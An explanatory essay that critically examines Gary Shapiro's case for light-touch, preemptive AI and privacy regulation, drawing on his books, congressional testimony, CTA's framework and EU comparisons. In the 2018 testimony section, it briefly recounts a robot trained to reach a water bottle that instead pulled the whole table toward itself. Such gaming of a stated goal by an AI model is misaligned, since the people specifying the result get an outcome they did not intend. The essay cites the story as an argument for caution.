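# Gary Shapiro on AI innovation and regulation

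## Shapiro, his trade association and his books

Gary Shapiro is an American lawyer, lobbyist and author. From 1991 until May 1, 2026, he ran the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a US trade body for companies that make and sell consumer technology. CTA owns CES, the technology trade show held in Las Vegas every January. In four books and well over a thousand columns, Shapiro has argued that the United States leads in technology because its companies can try things without first asking the government. He now applies this argument to artificial intelligence (AI), for which he wants one light set of national rules. He makes this case as a paid advocate for CTA.

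Shapiro entered the business in the late 1970s as a Georgetown law student, clerking for Ed Day, a Washington lawyer whose firm was defending Sony in a lawsuit over its Betamax, an early home video recorder. Hollywood's chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, led the campaign to get the machine off the market. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984. Shapiro tells the story at the start of his first book, *The Comeback* (2011), and a reviewer in The Washington Times called it a "gothic horror tale". He also chaired the Home Recording Rights Coalition, the manufacturers' campaign to keep recorders legal, and has fought copyright owners on and off ever since.

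He joined the association's staff in the early 1980s, took charge in 1991 and helped lead the switch from analog to high-definition television. According to the biography attached to his 2018 statement to Congress, *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, he had published more than 800 opinion pieces. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) put the count at over 1,500 in February 2026, when it announced that its president, Kinsey Fabrizio, would become chief executive on May 1. Shapiro remains executive chair, a post he has held since January 2026. He leads the board and still speaks for CTA and CES.

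In *The Power of Pivots*, Shapiro told Tews (2024) that he represented over 1,300 companies, 80 percent of them small. The larger members include some of the world's best-known brands. In 2018 CTA had counted more than 2,200 members. Dues pay for little of what CTA does. The Consumer Technology Association's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2022) lists $5.3 million from dues and $12.7 million from CES for 2021, when the pandemic pushed the show online. Dues, CES and other services had brought in $127.4 million the year before. By 2023 that figure had recovered to $103.2 million, out of total revenue of $115.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association*, a database entry built from tax filings. If dues stayed near their 2021 level, CES brought in roughly 85 percent of CTA's revenue in 2023. Shapiro's reported pay that year was $3.1 million, plus about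 $750,000 in other compensation.

CTA's interest in AI policy therefore differs a little from a software company's, because CTA sells exhibition space to companies with something new to show. A law that delayed AI products, or kept small firms from making them, would probably reduce the number of exhibitors as well as annoy CTA's members. In fairness, Shapiro set CTA's policy of not seeking government funding for the industry, so he is at least not lobbying for subsidies. He argues mostly from examples, and CTA's interest is a reason to check them, though it doesn't refute his arguments.

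### The regulatory terms

Shapiro wants what he calls light-touch regulation, meaning few, flexible rules that leave most decisions to companies, courts and voluntary standards. CTA's guidelines on personal wellness data, for example, are voluntary, so a company that makes a step-counting watch can adopt or ignore them.

Permissionless innovation is the principle that companies may sell new products without prior approval, while the law deals with harms as they appear. For example, someone who writes a recipe app can put it on a website the same evening without an agency reviewing it. Under precautionary regulation, developers must assess or reduce possible harms before release, as a drug company must test a medicine before pharmacies can stock it. In the Technology Liberation Front's *My Forthcoming Book on Artificial Intelligence Robotics Policy* (2022), Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who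 helped popularize permissionless innovation, objected to treating AI as "guilty until proven innocent". He rejected rigid mandates imposed before release, but described his approach as building on the core principles that supporters of precaution usually recommend.

Shapiro supports federal preemption for AI, which means that federal law would override state law on the same subject. Federal law sets the nutrition panel on a cereal box, for example, and a state generally cannot require a different one. Shapiro also wants light-touch regulation, which is a separate request because a strict federal law could preempt state laws just as a lenient one could.

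### Four books, two kinds of claim

*The Comeback* (2011) is the most openly political of the books. Publishers Weekly warned readers that it was "a book about policy, not technology". Shapiro builds it around a dinner in Qingdao in July 2008, at which a Chinese official pointed his thumb up for China and down for the United States. Shapiro decided the official was right and set out a recovery plan. According to Murray's *Catching Up, Getting Ahead* in The Wall Street Journal, the plan included work visas for foreign graduates, new trade agreements, lower corporate taxes, less government spending and weaker unions.

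Shapiro's plan rests on his theory that innovation comes from a mixture of individual liberty, limited government, immigration, property rights and several other factors. He concedes that he "can't deconstruct how each factor makes its individual contribution". This is awkward because his advice on regulation depends on knowing what limited government contributes by itself. Murray raised a related objection, asking why government has driven so much of China's growth if less government is the answer in America, and thought Shapiro had no answer.

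The book is not consistently libertarian either. Shapiro proposes raising the gasoline tax by five cents a gallon every six months for the foreseeable future, which would add a dollar after ten years. *Innovate or Languish*, a review in The American Spectator, calls this "surprisingly at odds" with the rest of the book. None of these reviewers mentions AI.

*Ninja Innovation* (2013) is mainly advice to managers. Shapiro compares successful companies to ninjas, who had few resources and had to improvise, and he concentrates on what he calls "the micro factors that lead to individual and organizational success" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). The book also discusses politics, and the reviewer at getAbstract, a book-summary service, complained of "off-topic, heated commentary about government" and preferred the epilogue, on how Shapiro built CES.

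Shapiro set out the political side of his argument in *Look to Ninja Innovators, Not Government, to Change the World*, an essay for lawyers published by the Federalist Society. Struggling companies, he wrote, can innovate or they can beg Washington for help. He praises Alan Mulally, who became chief executive of Ford in 2006. Ford was then heading for a $12.7 billion loss, and four years later it reported a $6.6 billion profit. Shapiro says Mulally did this without joining the other carmakers in asking for a taxpayer handout. Ford did stay out of the bailout that rescued General Motors and Chrysler. But Mulally appeared before Congress alongside their chief executives in late 2008 and asked for a standby line of credit, and in 2009 Ford accepted a $5.9 billion federal loan to make more efficient cars.

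Stories like this one led Shapiro to a rule for legislators and judges: the law "must always err on the side of innovation and progress". He cited a current example, Aereo, a start-up that streamed broadcast television over the internet, and noted that courts had twice sided with it against the networks. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which then went bankrupt.

Shapiro takes up AI in *Ninja Future* (2019). In the first chapter, which can be sampled on Perlego, he predicts that automation and AI will make some jobs obsolete and create new kinds of work. His precedent is the cash machine. He says bank tellers feared it, yet their number nearly doubled between 1970 and 2010 because banks could afford to open more branches. He adds that the number of branches is now falling, partly because of mobile banking and AI, so the example can suggest job gains or losses depending on the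 period chosen. On policy, Shapiro mostly asks whether governments will give the industry "breathing room to innovate" or squash new technologies in their infancy. A later part of the book is titled "Risk, Reward, and Regulation".

The newest book, *Pivot or Die*, came out on October 8, 2024. The Consumer Technology Association's *Gary Shapiro Launches New Book* (2024) credits its introduction to Ed Bastian, the head of Delta Air Lines, whom Shapiro had booked to speak at CES the following January. A pivot, as CEI's *Safeguarding innovation from bureaucracy* (2025) relays his definition, is a deliberate change of direction that leaves core beliefs intact. Shapiro sorts pivots into four types:

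| Pivot | What prompts it | Shapiro's example |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | A new company is still looking for its business | YouTube began as a video dating site |
| Forced | Outside events leave no choice | Best Buy brought orders out to customers' cars within days of the COVID shutdown |
| Failure | The present business is losing | Panasonic, under pressure from Korean and Chinese rivals, moved into car batteries |
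| Success | A strong company risks its own product | Amazon, a bookseller, launched the Kindle |

All of this is advice to managers, and much of it is sensible. The policy claims are separate. According to Richard Morrison in FEE's *Adapting to Survive* (2025), Shapiro ends the book with a "miniature manifesto" on cutting the national debt, supporting science education, reforming antitrust enforcement and committing to free trade. The passages on AI that John Tamny quoted in RealClearMarkets (2024) concern products: a "digital twin" that lets a family talk with a dead relative, software that may decode animal communication, and a robot tennis opponent. Tamny and Morrison report no proposal in the book for regulating AI. While promoting the book, Shapiro said in GamesBeat's *Pivoting in politics, tech, antitrust and economic growth* that he did not think companies wanted anything from government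 on generative AI "other than guardrails". He also granted in that interview that government had often been the biggest customer for new telecommunications technology.

Tamny points out that Shapiro contradicts himself by wanting the United States to "build an innovation strategy" while reporting that even in a boom some 75 percent of startups fail to return their investors' capital. Tamny asks who in Washington would write the strategy if professional investors are wrong that often. Morrison, another free-market reviewer, also takes the book's stories as evidence against economic planning.

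They may be right about planning, but Shapiro's stories don't carry over so easily to safety rules. When Amazon's smartphone flopped, Amazon and its shareholders bore the loss. It makes sense for a company to act early and learn from failure when the failure is its own. This supports a rule that the law should favor innovation only if the harm from a bad product falls mainly on the company and its willing customers, or if courts can repair it later. That is roughly true for a bicycle maker that moves into batteries. Shapiro needs it to be true of AI as well, but nothing in the four books, judging by their reviews and excerpts, argues for it directly.

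### The Fortune column of April 2026

A month before he stepped down as chief executive, Shapiro (2026) argued in *The biggest mistake CEOs make with AI* that history does not support the fear that AI tools will destroy established software companies. "New technologies rarely wipe out whole industries," he wrote; they change them for the better. He thinks leaders run a bigger risk by following the crowd and mistaking consensus for truth.

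Shapiro takes his first example of a mistaken prediction from his own industry. He says experts predicted more than once that online marketplaces would replace trade shows like CES, but executives hurried back after months of COVID isolation. The figures mostly support this. CTA's revenue from services, nearly all of it from CES in a normal year, fell from $124.6 million in 2019 to $18.3 million in 2021 and had recovered most of that loss by 2023. The Consumer Technology Association's *CES 2026 Audit Shows Four Percent Growth in Participation* (2026) puts attendance at the latest show at 148,392. Shapiro says crowds have also expected too much of new products, and he lists 3D television, the metaverse and recordable CDs.

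He then reviews his past predictions. He deserves some credit for including his mistakes, which few lobbyists publish. He was too optimistic about Microsoft Bob (a cartoonish 1990s interface for personal computers), 3D printing and some early education software. He was right, despite many doubters, about movie rentals and online video, internet commerce standards, HDTV and over-the-counter hearing aids.

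The column offers less guidance on AI than it appears to. If the consensus was too pessimistic about trade shows and too optimistic about 3D television, a manager learns very little from knowing the consensus. Shapiro lists no case in which it was correct. His advice to look at "incentives, real behavior, and outcomes" is good, but a manager who follows it may well end up agreeing with everyone else. He also exempts one consensus from scrutiny when he praises the Trump administration's national AI framework and warns of "50 different state rules" without putting that forecast to the same test. This is perhaps the consensus he would find hardest to question, because a trade association exists to voice what its members agree on.

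The claim about industries is hard to reconcile with *Ninja Future* (2019), where Shapiro named the end of classified advertising, the closing of newspapers and the disappearance of video rental stores among the changes that few people saw coming. Yet movie rental was one of his good calls in 2026. Both statements can be true if "industry" means something as broad as home entertainment, which survived while the rental shops closed. But the claim is then less reassuring, because software could flourish while many of today's software companies, whose fate was the question, fail.

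One story in the column conflicts with his general position. He says senior regulators asked him in the late 1990s whether the switch to digital television would hurt viewers, and he told them to worry about banks "pushing mortgages on people who could not afford them". That lending ended in federal bailouts. If he remembers it correctly, he saw a harmful product early and wanted regulators to look at it before it did damage.

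### From the VCR to a general rule

Shapiro's original example is the video recorder, and it supports part of his argument. The film studios predicted that the recorder would ruin them, asked the courts to stop it, and lost. They went on to earn large sums from films on cassette, a market that a win in court might have closed off. An incumbent's forecast of disaster therefore seems to be weak evidence for a ban, because the incumbent would profit from the ban even if the forecast were wrong. This is relevant to arguments about AI, where established businesses also ask for protection.

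Shapiro's examples fall well short of showing that the law should always favor the new product. He picked them from fights he took part in, and he won most of those fights. Even the failures he admits to were products that disappointed buyers and investors. Microsoft Bob, for example, did no harm to people who never used it. These examples cannot show how permissionless innovation performs when a product injures people who don't use it, or when the injury takes years to appear, which is when people ask for precautionary rules.

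Some of his successes also needed the government. Hearing aids reached ordinary store shelves because Congress, with CTA's support, passed a law requiring regulators to allow it. That law fits his outlook well enough because it removed a barrier, but the switch to digital television was closer to a national plan. Federal regulators adopted the technical standard, and Congress set the date on which stations had to stop analog broadcasts.

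Shapiro leaves a further case from his own career off the list in Fortune. According to his 2018 biography, the US Environmental Protection Agency honored him for helping to create the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection. Electronics makers used to clean circuit boards with solvents containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies had sold these chemicals for decades before scientists worked out in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Customers couldn't see the damage, and no single company had much reason to stop. In 1987 governments agreed on a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cut CFC use. The cooperative then helped companies share substitutes. Shapiro likes this sort of voluntary work, but the companies were working to a deadline that governments had set.

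## Testimony and a proposed national framework, 2018 to 2023

In prepared testimony to a House subcommittee on April 18, 2018, Shapiro asked Congress not to single out AI for over-regulation and said he saw no need for a "high-profile top-down initiative" from Washington. He wrote that private companies, "supported by government research and light-touch regulation", had given the country a "winning formula" that produced the internet. In his spoken testimony, he replaced government research with "a qualified talent pool". Shapiro (2018) used the spoken version again the next day in *How America can Prepare for and Embrace the AI Revolution*. The written version is more historically accurate, since the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded.

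Shapiro wanted the government to set goals. In the House Oversight Committee transcript *Game Changers* (2018), he suggests a date by which the country would halve its road deaths, and says Congress could declare such a goal even if it couldn't easily pass a law. Companies would then work out how to meet it. He offers three precedents from his own career: high-definition television, internet commerce, and privacy rules for wearable devices such as fitness trackers.

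Shapiro incorrectly told the subcommittee that industry had carried out the switch to HDTV with no government money. Congress set the deadline for broadcasters and also provided up to $1.5 billion for coupons that helped households buy converter boxes for their old televisions. Shapiro said little about internet commerce, except that he had worked on it in Virginia with both parties.

The wearables example is the most relevant to AI because the companies restrained themselves. CTA brought the device makers together, and they agreed to explain clearly what they collected, to let customers opt out, and not to sell the data without permission. Shapiro said he knew of no data breach involving wearables. Three weeks earlier, Under Armour had announced that intruders had taken account details of about 150 million users of MyFitnessPal, its diet and exercise app. An app is not a wearable, so his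 statement may have been accurate. But the absence of breaches wouldn't show that companies kept their promise not to sell data without permission, since a company can sell data without a breach.

Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked why the industry had no similar standard for the online privacy terms that people click through. Shapiro admitted he had stopped reading those terms himself. He doubted that companies would agree on a standard without "some concern the government would instead". If companies set voluntary standards only because they expect a law otherwise, a firm promise of light regulation could weaken the voluntary work he prefers. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher who testified beside him, explained why companies might hold back. He said engineers already knew how to learn from data while hiding the individuals in it, but the methods took great skill,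 and some companies wanted to see the data because their business depended on it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, shared some of Shapiro's doubts about regulation. He thought existing legal tools could not keep up with AI and hoped that researchers would develop norms about what to publish and how to test for dangers. But he also asked the government to measure what AI systems could do as they improved, partly through public competitions, so that it could regulate "before harm occurs". Shapiro also favored measurement, though he spoke of it mainly as a way to define and track national goals.

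Clark also described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. The robot learned to pull the whole table toward itself. He told the story to urge caution about software that predicts crime, but it is also a problem for Shapiro's advice that agencies buying AI should specify results, not technical details, because the robot had delivered the result. Buchanan said researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of work on AI safety and called the risk severe. Shapiro raised jobs, bias and data security but did not mention safety research.

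Issa then asked whether Congress should limit the liability of companies that follow best practices. Shapiro said companies would welcome a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard. He compared it to the law that limits a credit card holder's liability to $50, which he said had helped people move from cash to cards. This example supports nearly the opposite policy, because a safe harbor would protect the companies selling AI, while the $50 limit protects customers and gives the card industry a reason to stop fraud by making it bear the rest of the loss.

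Buchanan supported safe harbors only for practices that really protected people. He worried that an industry might agree on practices that were far from the best and then think its work was done. Issa replied with the case of a man who lost a limb on a lathe made in 1932 and sued the manufacturer some fifty years later. He thought a manufacturer should answer only to the standards of its day. That is reasonable for a lathe, which, as Issa pointed out, the manufacturer no longer controls, but a company that runs an AI service on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time.

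### The framework and its safe harbor

By 2023 Shapiro had a fuller proposal. That September, the Consumer Technology Association announced a national AI policy framework in *CTA Outlines Approach Governing AI Policy, Research and Standards* (2023). On November 8, Shapiro presented it to a Senate AI Insight Forum session on privacy and liability in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro, President and CEO, Consumer Technology Association* (2023). Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had organized the invitation-only forum series.

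CTA based its framework on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. NIST published this guide in January 2023, and companies may use as much of it as they like. It divides the work into four activities:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the risks of AI and what procedures they must follow.
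- **Map:** work out where people will use a system and whom it could hurt.
- **Measure:** test for those harms.
- **Manage:** deal with the most serious ones first.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wants Congress to make this sort of voluntary work a legal duty. Under the proposal in its two-page summary, *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into service, would have to adopt procedures covering all four activities. They would have further duties for "high-risk" systems. CTA's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024) added a third group, implementers, who use a system's output in their own work. For high-risk uses, implementers would have to reduce certain risks and also meet the duties of developers and deployers. CTA gave self-driving cars as an example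 of higher risk and a program that writes shopping lists as an example of lower risk.

This is stricter than Shapiro's talk of a light touch might suggest. In return, Congress would override all state and local AI regulations, and companies that certified their compliance would get a safe harbor. In the same comments, however, CTA asked NIST to keep its coming guidance on generative AI voluntary and to avoid even an implicit mandate. Perhaps CTA wanted Congress, rather than NIST, to impose the duties. But that would base a legal duty on guidance that CTA valued because companies could use "all, or part" of it.

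Suppose the developer is a company with twenty employees that sells software for ranking job applications. The deployer is a recruitment website that offers the software to employers, and the implementer is a bakery chain that uses the rankings to decide whom to interview. To certify itself, the software company first puts a manager in charge of the risks. She notices that the software might rank people lower if they took time off to raise children. She tests it on pairs of applications that differ only in that career gap, finds that the gap lowers an applicant's ranking by several places, and has the engineers correct the problem. The company records this work and signs a statement that its procedures meet the standard. No outsider has to look at the tests. The company could instead pay an auditor to certify it, but in Shapiro's description both routes lead to the safe harbor.

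Shapiro did not tell the senators which claims the safe harbor would block, or what would happen to a company that certified falsely. Suppose the program also marks down older applicants, a flaw nobody tested for, and one of them sues. If the safe harbor covers injuries, the certificate might end his case. If it covers only the duty to have proper procedures, the company avoids a fine but still has to defend the lawsuit. In 2018, Issa had suggested a position between these two, making liability "nonpunitive" for companies that do the right things. The company might then compensate the applicant for his loss but not pay punitive damages. CTA says existing law applies to AI, which suggests an age discrimination claim would survive.

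The narrow version is easy to defend because it rewards companies for doing the tests. The broad version would let a company use its own paperwork as a defense against a claim by someone it had hurt. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, part of a federal report on AI accountability, notes that few commenters discussed safe harbors. Some of them shared this worry, doubting that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harms connected with their systems. A number wanted one for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

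### The trillion-dollar estimate

Shapiro also asked the senators for a federal privacy law that would preempt state laws rather than set a minimum that states could add to. He wanted it to be technology-neutral, so that the same rule would apply whatever tool a company used. Without a preemptive law, he wrote, the economy would lose more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses paying over $200 billion of it. He took these figures from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that also favors preemption.

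Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, listed 15 kinds of restriction on personal data and gave each state a point for each one it had passed since 2003. They added a fraction of every other state's points, because a company in Ohio may have customers in California. The fraction was larger for states with more of the country's consumer business and advertising. Then they multiplied each state's score by a measure of how much an industry spends on software per worker, and compared the result with that industry's profits.

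Each one-point increase in this index was associated with 0.39 percent lower profits. Castro and colleagues treated a point as one restriction, although a restriction moves the index by different amounts in different industries because of the software multiplier. They counted California's main privacy law as ten restrictions, so they estimated its cost inside the state at 3.9 percent of $1.19 trillion in profits, or about $46 billion a year.

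Finally, they imagined all fifty states passing privacy laws over fifteen years, 32 of them in the first five, based on how quickly states had passed laws on reporting data breaches. The cost of complying with other states' laws came to $98 billion in year five and $112 billion in year fifteen. Ten years at that level would total just over $1 trillion.

Shapiro wrote that the cost "will" exceed $1 trillion, but Castro and colleagues called this a rough projection and wrote that it "could". He also blamed the current patchwork of state laws, although the estimate is for a future in which 32 to 50 states have such laws. The method doesn't justify that much confidence. Castro and colleagues adjusted for the size of each state's economy but not for other lasting differences between states, so they could have mistaken the effect of something else about California for an effect of its privacy rules.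 They also did not subtract the cost of complying with a federal law or count the value of privacy to the people who gain it.

States have passed privacy laws more slowly than the estimate assumed. Johnson (2026), in *The State of Privacy*, a later ITIF report, counted 21 broad state privacy laws in June 2026. Nineteen define personal data the same way, and Johnson found more agreement than disagreement among the laws. Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, observed that most states had followed Virginia's model, while California and Maryland were stricter. This should lower the cost, because a company that has built a tool for deleting customers' data in Virginia can probably use it in Iowa. Johnson and Crenshaw still want a federal law, and the remaining differences do cost companies something, but the trillion-dollar figure is a poor guide to that cost.

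A federal law could also leave people with less protection than they have now. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Congress in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* that weak rules combined with broad preemption were worse than no federal privacy law. Shapiro asked for uniform protections without naming any, so his statement cannot settle that disagreement.

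### Lawsuits and theoretical risks

Shapiro pointed to two laws from the 1990s as precedents for protection from lawsuits. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts generally cannot treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a site from copyright claims over its users' uploads if it meets certain conditions, such as removing a file when the owner complains. Both laws deal mainly with material that other people supply. Section 230 is therefore a weak precedent for AI, because if a chatbot falsely tells someone that his neighbor has been to prison, no user wrote the accusation. The DMCA is a better one, because a site keeps its protection only if it does something for the injured person.

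Shapiro said he wanted to stop "frivolous and unfounded lawsuits", but judges can already dismiss those. Section 230 also stops some well-founded lawsuits, so he was asking for considerably more if he wanted the same protection for AI. He also told the senators that courts had handled new questions of product liability well, which makes the need for that protection less obvious. Permissionless innovation relies on the courts, so the case for it weakens as Congress blocks more claims.

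He also asked that the rules address real risks rather than "theoretical or exaggerated scenarios". Few people would defend a rule against an exaggerated risk, but every harm is theoretical until it happens, and Clark had wanted measurement so that the government could act before then. CTA did not apply the principle strictly either. Three months later, it told NIST that better ways to test AI models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons would be useful, which was sensible even though the danger was still theoretical. Shapiro's trillion-dollar figure also relied on a theoretical scenario, in which all fifty states had their own privacy laws.

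### Copyright and AI training

Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Sony won the Betamax case on this ground, so Shapiro had reason to trust it. In 2023 he called fair use indispensable for training generative AI. He argued that neither reading a work nor storing it briefly for a lawful purpose can infringe copyright, and that only the "final work product" should raise concerns.

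The courts have since accepted part of this. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training their models. Judge Vince Chhabria warned that such copying would often be illegal, because AI could flood the market with competing works. Judge William Alsup held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that the settlement won final approval in July 2026. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled.

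Shapiro's view of training has therefore held up fairly well so far for generative AI, but his claim about the final product has not. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books, regardless of what its models wrote. ROSS lost even though it showed its users court opinions without the Westlaw summaries.

### What changed after 2018

In 2018 Shapiro was content to leave privacy largely to the Federal Trade Commission and voluntary guidelines. He did not ask for a federal privacy law or for preemption of state laws. California passed its privacy law two months later. By 2023 he wanted Congress to pass national privacy and AI laws that would override state laws, and CTA had accepted that companies should have legal duties to manage the risks of AI.

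Much of the framework was already present in 2018. When asked at a hearing that year whether the authorities should use software to predict crime, Shapiro said it depended on the risk. He favored it for airport security but was more doubtful about using it in decisions to release prisoners. He also welcomed safe harbors at the same hearing. Some of his wording stayed the same in later years, including the line that no single policy decision or government action would guarantee American leadership.

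His remark that companies act when they fear the government probably explains much of the change. In the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2024), he urged Congress to pass preemptive AI rules "amid hundreds of state bills". CTA had offered to accept national duties when state legislatures were threatening to impose their own. If Congress removed that threat without enacting the duties, companies would have much less reason to accept them.

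## Comparing the United States with Europe and China, 2018 to 2025

Shapiro supports his case for light regulation by comparing countries. He argues that Europe regulates first and has few large technology companies, China directs its industry centrally, and the United States leads because it does neither. He called the Chinese and European approaches to AI "undesirable extremes" in his 2023 statement to the Senate forum. He wrote in *Trump gets it right on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that American companies lead thanks to policies "that allow innovation without asking for permission".

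The three economies differ in many ways besides regulation, so comparing them can't easily isolate the effect of regulation. The dates of the laws help, because a law cannot have caused a gap that opened before the law took effect.

### Europe's missing giants

At the House hearing in April 2018, Shapiro said the United States had over 150 "unicorns" (companies valued at $1 billion or more), while Europe had "maybe a handful". Lists from the period also put the United States first, but they show a couple of dozen or more in Europe and rank China, which Shapiro left out, second. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he gave several reasons for the gap, including the First Amendment, diversity and a habit of questioning, and said "part of it" was that Americans took more risks in exchanging information.

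He was criticizing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It requires organizations to have a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for using personal data about people in the EU, and lets those people see their data and often demand its deletion. A running app also has to tell a user in Lyon why it collects her location. GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018, five weeks after the hearing, so it could not have caused the shortage of unicorns that Shapiro described.

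Shapiro returned to the subject in an April 2024 RealClearWorld column, *Rather than Innovating on its Own, Europe is Kneecapping American Tech*. He wrote that 36 of the world's fifty largest technology companies were American, ten were East Asian and three were European, and that Europe had not produced a $100 billion technology company in thirty years. This time he gave one main reason, borrowed from the consultant Klon Kitchen: European legislators "regulate first and ask questions later".

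The figures hold up fairly well. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reviewed Europe's economy for the European Commission that September. *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) reported that nobody had built an EU company worth over €100 billion from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion were founded in that period. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that Draghi counted four European companies in the top fifty, one more than Shapiro did.

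The phrase "from scratch" excludes ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced AI chips. ASML was worth over $300 billion in 2024, but Philips and a partner had set it up in 1984. Shapiro's thirty-year claim soon became outdated, because Spotify, which two Swedes founded in 2006, passed $100 billion in market value in early 2025, after nearly seven years under GDPR.

The dates are a bigger problem for him. The column blamed two laws:

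- **The AI Act** bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants. Csernatoni (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the philosophy behind it as strongly precautionary. It entered into force in August 2024, four months after the column.
- **The Digital Markets Act** restricts how the largest online platforms, or "gatekeepers", treat their rivals and customers. Apple, for instance, has to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from competing stores. Gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, a month before the column.

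Neither law could have stopped anyone from building a European Google in the decades before they existed. The laws may make it harder to build one now, but Shapiro's count of large companies isn't evidence of that.

### The Digital Markets Act as a trade barrier

Shapiro also accused the EU of using the Digital Markets Act to "strip the value out of American competitors". Of the first six companies designated as gatekeepers under the Act, five were American and one was Chinese. He wanted American leaders to call such measures "discriminatory and predatory barriers to trade". ICLE, a free-market research center, also wants the US government to list European digital rules as trade barriers, but it opposes responding with tariffs.

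The law selects gatekeepers mainly by their size and number of users. A list with no European companies could be a sign of discrimination, but it would also be expected if Europe has as few large platforms as Shapiro says. His warning that the investigations under way could cost Alphabet, Apple and Meta tens of billions of dollars in fines looks exaggerated so far. The first fines under the act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

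Shapiro's better example was iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Amazon dropped its plan to buy the company in January 2024 after the European Commission objected, and iRobot laid off nearly a third of its staff. Shapiro argued that iRobot had needed Amazon's resources to compete with Chinese rivals. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. This is close to the outcome Shapiro feared, though nobody can know whether Amazon would have saved the company. However, the case concerned merger control, so it provides little evidence about the effects of privacy or AI rules.

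### Medical records

Shapiro's most serious charge in 2018 was that GDPR would "kill people" by preventing one hospital from sending medical information to another in the same region. The regulation permits such transfers. It generally bans the use of health data but makes exceptions, including for treatment by professionals who have a duty of confidentiality and for protecting the vital interests of a patient who cannot consent. A hospital in Lyon can send an unconscious patient's scans to a specialist across town. GDPR could still cause delays, because national laws may add conditions and a nervous administrator may refuse a transfer that the law allows.

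Later in the same hearing, Shapiro complained that patients in the United States, which does not have GDPR, could not easily move their records either. He said everyone "has to start from zero" and that the paper files people carried in communist countries were simpler.

Shapiro would have had a stronger case if he had discussed research. In *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), three networks of European academies reported that GDPR was obstructing the transfer of health data to scientists outside Europe, and that this had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with the US National Institutes of Health in 2019. Slower medical research can also lead to deaths, though it is hard to estimate how many.

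### What GDPR did to investment and apps

Economists have found larger costs than those in Shapiro's anecdotes. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 percent, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40 percent.

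The American comparison helps rule out a worldwide slump, which would have affected both sides. But the study covers only a few months after May 2018, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. The comparison also can't distinguish a European decline from a boom in American investment.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. They estimated that app use, and the benefit consumers get from it, would be about a third lower in the long run. These estimates do not count any gains in privacy. Some of the missing apps were surely no loss, but because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, the drop in launches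 probably also reduced the number of successful apps.

These studies are good evidence that GDPR reduced innovation. They don't show that it put Europe behind America, because American companies with users in Europe have to comply too. Still, an American start-up, unlike a Spanish one, can grow at home before it deals with GDPR. Large companies, most of which are American, can also spread legal costs over more customers.

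### Other reasons for Europe's position

Money is probably a bigger obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that many of Europe's brightest start-ups were setting up elsewhere for lack of funding, and cited Amazon Web Services research that found up to four in ten would consider leaving Europe to grow. Google bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, in 2014, four years before GDPR took effect. The law professor Anu Bradford, whose argument Daniel Solove summarizes on TeachPrivacy, blames scarce funding and punitive bankruptcy laws. Fewer people will start a business if failure can leave them in debt for years.

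Europe's single market also remains divided. EPICENTER's *Draghi's Dilemma* (2025) says that differing national rules hamper trade within the EU as much as a 45 percent tariff on goods and a 110 percent tariff on services. Economists usually infer such numbers from how little countries trade with one another, so the estimates may also reflect differences in language and taste. Draghi also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This hurts AI more than most software because data centers use so much electricity.

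In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue that bureaucracy holds start-ups back and that AI rules are a separate matter. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but Sten Tamkivi invests in European start-ups and has a financial interest in their growth.

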